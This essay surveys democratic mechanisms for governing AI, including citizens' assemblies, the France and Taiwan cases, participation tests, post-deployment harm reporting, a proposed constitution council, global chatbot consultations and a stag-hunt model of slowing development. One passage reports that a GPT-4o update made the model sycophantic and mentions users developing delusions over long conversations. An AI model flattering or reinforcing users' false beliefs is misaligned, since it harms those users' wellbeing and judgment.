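A citizens' assembly with human facilitators can be very well run and still lack binding force. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulation. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, spent months working with experts and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three within days, including a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, and the climate law of 2021 weakened or left out many of the others. At their last session, the members gave the government poor marks for its response.

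In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, the government made a promise that it kept for a while. *조롱만 하는 SNS?*, an article on the Korean news site Pressian, reports that about 900 people cast more than 30,000 votes on Polis in 2015, and 95% agreed that the government should use the occasion to improve the taxi industry. Uber, taxi groups and three ministries then met while nearly 2,000 people watched online. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get commercial licences, and the transport ministry promised to change the rules in line with the consensus. But in 2016 a change in the law increased the fines for Uber drivers. Uber left the country, and its drivers protested against the government. It later returned by working with car-rental companies, but the dispute continued.

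A French or Taiwanese parliament that overrides a consultation can claim its own mandate, and voters can remove it. A company that overrides one answers mainly to its shareholders and customers, most of whom will never hear about the decision. A company's promise therefore needs to be more binding than a president's, though its directors may find that harder to arrange. Meta once let Facebook users vote on some of its policies, but according to Frazier, the effort failed because of low turnout.

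Complete commitment can also go wrong. If Anthropic had promised to release whatever model the public's constitution produced, it would have had to release the first version, which was too cautious to be useful. A veto on narrow grounds published beforehand, as at L2, seems a better place to start. The company could reject a rule for making the model useless or breaking the law, but not for costing money, and it would have to explain any rejection to the participants.

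Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether the public's input had any effect. A standard fairness condition in social choice theory, anonymity, requires that the outcome not depend on who holds which preference. As Bachmann and colleagues observe, a company can satisfy it by ignoring everyone. They suggest testing for "participation" as well, which means that nobody should end up worse off for having stated their preferences. If $f$ is the AI system, $X$ a request and $P_i$ what person $i$ has asked for, then for every person

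$$f(X,P_1,\dots,P_n)\succeq_i f(X,P_1,\dots,P_{i-1},P_{i+1},\dots,P_n),$$

where $\succeq_i$ means that person $i$ likes the first outcome at least as much as the second. (The published formula has the two sides the other way round, presumably by mistake.) Few systems will pass every time, so Bachmann and colleagues would count how often they fail.

They also describe a simpler version, which compares the system's answers with and without public input. Anthropic could have done this with its two research models. If the participants had preferred the model built without their input, that would have shown a serious failure in the process.

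### People outside the sample

In every public process, someone has to choose which public to consult before there are any participants, so the participants can't make that choice. Anthropic chose adults in the United States. OpenAI recruited in 19 countries, but about a third of its 1,000 participants were American, which leaves an average of roughly 37 people for each of the other countries. Samples that small can suggest that people in two countries see a question differently, but they can't establish what either country thinks.

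In a sample of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, about 180 would be Indian and about 40 American. Many of the Indian participants might never use the product, while an American user would have little influence over a tool she relies on every day. A sample of only users, however, would leave out other people whom those users can harm. I don't see a neutral solution, but organisers could choose whom to sample based on the question. Users have a good claim to decide a chatbot's defaults, but when the question is about limits that protect third parties, the sample has to include people who have never used the product.

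A national decision can also affect people in other countries. If a large country required every model its government buys to follow certain rules, developers might well apply those rules everywhere, because maintaining a single version is cheaper. People in Lagos would then have an assistant whose rules another country's public had approved.

### Withdrawing consent after release

So far, the public has given input while developers were writing rules, before anyone could see the rules' effects. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think this leaves out half of democracy, because citizens' consent to a government is ongoing and can be withdrawn. They would give people affected by an AI system a similar power through a standing channel for reporting problems.

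Under this mechanism, people affected by a particular system report bad experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns. If a pattern meets a certain condition, the administrator takes a corresponding action, such as publishing a warning or returning to an earlier version. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a regulator or charity.

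This differs from an ordinary complaints department because it combines people's reports. The US consumer finance agency passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns across those complaints led to further enforcement or legislation. By contrast, the American system for reporting vaccine side effects looks for problems that occur unusually often. Its reports later helped researchers establish that the risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men, a pattern no single doctor could have seen. The FairFare project collected pay data from rideshare drivers, which helped them organise and led to new legislation.

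Users of ChatGPT managed something like this informally after an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, Reddit posts described people who had developed severe spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation, but these brought no comparable response. Dai and colleagues accept that the delusions were harder to fix. They also suspect that Twitter's likes and reposts made it clear that many people shared the same complaint, while Reddit threads read as individual stories. Whether a company responds to a problem shouldn't depend on whether people find it funny enough to share.

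The number of reports is a poor guide to harm because some people are more willing to complain than others. Suppose a model harms 200 teachers and 400 cleaners. If 10% of the teachers and 5% of the cleaners report it, the administrator receives 20 reports from each group and might conclude that the harm is equal. Dai and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. A rival or a campaign group could also flood the system with reports.

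The larger difficulty is that reporting a problem isn't the same as withdrawing consent. If OpenAI ran such a system, it would choose the condition, interpret the reports and decide what to do. Dai and colleagues warn that a developer could ignore the results. An outside administrator would have less information and no control over the model. One could combine Dai and colleagues' mechanism with L4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. When verified reports reached a threshold set in advance, a panel chosen by lottery would meet, hear from the developer and the people affected, and decide whether the model stays in use. The panel would also have to hear from satisfied users, because some may depend on the model and could be harmed if it were withdrawn.

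### A council that chooses constitutions

Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council is the most detailed of the institutions proposed in 2026. A lottery would select 100 Americans who broadly represent the country. They would receive three months of training and serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions, and the federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three. Developers, research organisations and universities could submit constitutions, as could any group that collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would analyse the submissions, test models trained on them, and recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. After two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

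The proposal gives the public's decisions force more cleverly than any developer's exercise has. No company would have to comply, but each would have a strong financial reason to, and Frazier expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. The two-year terms would let the public change its mind, though slowly. The members would also learn far more about their subject than the people who voted on Anthropic's principles did, or even the members of Ireland's citizens' assembly on drug use.

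I think the proposal is weaker on the agenda. The council couldn't decide whether a developer may release a model or write a constitution of its own. Developers have the staff to write polished submissions, so the council might choose three companies' existing documents, and companies could then pick the least demanding of the three. CAISI and experts from government and industry would train the members, which gives the executive branch and the developers considerable influence over what members regard as reasonable. This might also make the council seem less legitimate, since Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either government or industry on AI safeguards.

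Somebody would also have to define what counts as following a constitution. In SpecEval, models complied with their developers' own rules in 64% to 82% of test answers. The government might have no model to buy if it required 100% compliance, but with a threshold of 80%, the failed answers could include all the ones that mattered most to the council. CAISI would therefore need separate pass marks for different rules, and the council should probably set them.

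### A question to a billion users

In Fortune in 2023, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Sorota and Tang, called for the world's citizens to deliberate on how to govern AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she now worries that there may not be time to do this properly, and proposes to begin with a consultation through the chatbots themselves. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reportedly have roughly a billion monthly users, who could be asked in the same week what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it.

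AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months and show where regions disagree. Real people would then discuss the draft online in groups with AI facilitators. If time allowed, national assemblies and referendums would follow, and finally a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, change or replace the text. Landemore compares the result's intended status to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face consequences for openly violating.

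She acknowledges that the participants in the first draft might not represent humanity, and that the models that summarise their views have values of their own. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of those countries. She thinks using several models in dialogue would help a little, because it could leave a record of their disagreements. She also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions.

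The consultation's size wouldn't make its participants representative. Suppose an eighth of the world's people use a chatbot, and that 30% of users and 60% of non-users want a ban on AI companions for children. Worldwide support is then about 56%. If ten million users answered, the consultation would put support very close to 30%, while a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would probably land within three points of the true figure. It is also awkward for chatbot companies to ask the public who should govern them. And since the early draft would influence every later discussion, the people it left out would start by arguing against a text that hundreds of millions had apparently approved.

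The later stages would answer much of this, but they are expensive and need governments. If money or time ran out after the first stage, the result would be a declaration with many participants but little deliberation. I'd therefore start with a few thousand people chosen by lottery in many countries. They too could meet online within months, and the mass consultation could supply them with arguments.

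### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, addresses how fast AI development should go, which developers have so far decided themselves. It compares the race between developers to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch the stag only if they all work together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They all prefer a share of the stag, and they go after hares only when they stop trusting one another.

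Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each developer, racing ahead is worth 6, and a failed slowdown is worth nothing to those who kept their word. A developer with four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, expects $10\times0.9^4\approx6.6$ from slowing down, so it slows down. If the chance is 85%, it expects 5.2, so it races. A small loss of trust is enough to end the slowdown, so reliable evidence about what rivals are doing is very valuable.

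Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give outside evaluators access to their systems similar to what employees have. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators whom the developers engage, and who apply the developers' own thresholds, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and states. This would ask the public a better question than most public-input exercises have. But it is less clear why the US or Chinese government would trust such an assembly more than technical inspectors from a country they both trust, especially as each government could pressure members living under its control.

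### What governments and developers have taken up

Frazier (2026) opens *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang for the legal site Lawfare, by saying that demand for AI regulation has surged but polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge particular proposals. Tang's best example is an assembly that Taiwan's government held in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for ideas. It then selected 447 people who mirrored the population, and they deliberated in groups of ten, with AI only facilitating. Tang says an idea advanced only if it persuaded the other nine people in the group.

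Requiring all nine other members of a group to agree is a demanding rule. If a fifth of the population can't be persuaded of an idea, all nine will agree in only about 13% of groups, so divisive ideas will mostly disappear, as they did from the American public's constitution. But the exercise has a better claim to normative legitimacy than a company's private consultation, because the question was about harm to third parties and was asked by a government that can legislate.

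Citizens' Track on AI is an international campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of how governments negotiate about AI. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the AI & Democracy Foundation, which maintains the Democracy Levels. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. A citizens' track could put questions on the agenda that no company would ask about itself, but governments would still decide what to do with the answers.

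Developers have made more progress in reaching people than in giving them power. Landemore reports that in one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope for from it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. A small internal team had written it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but without a public process.
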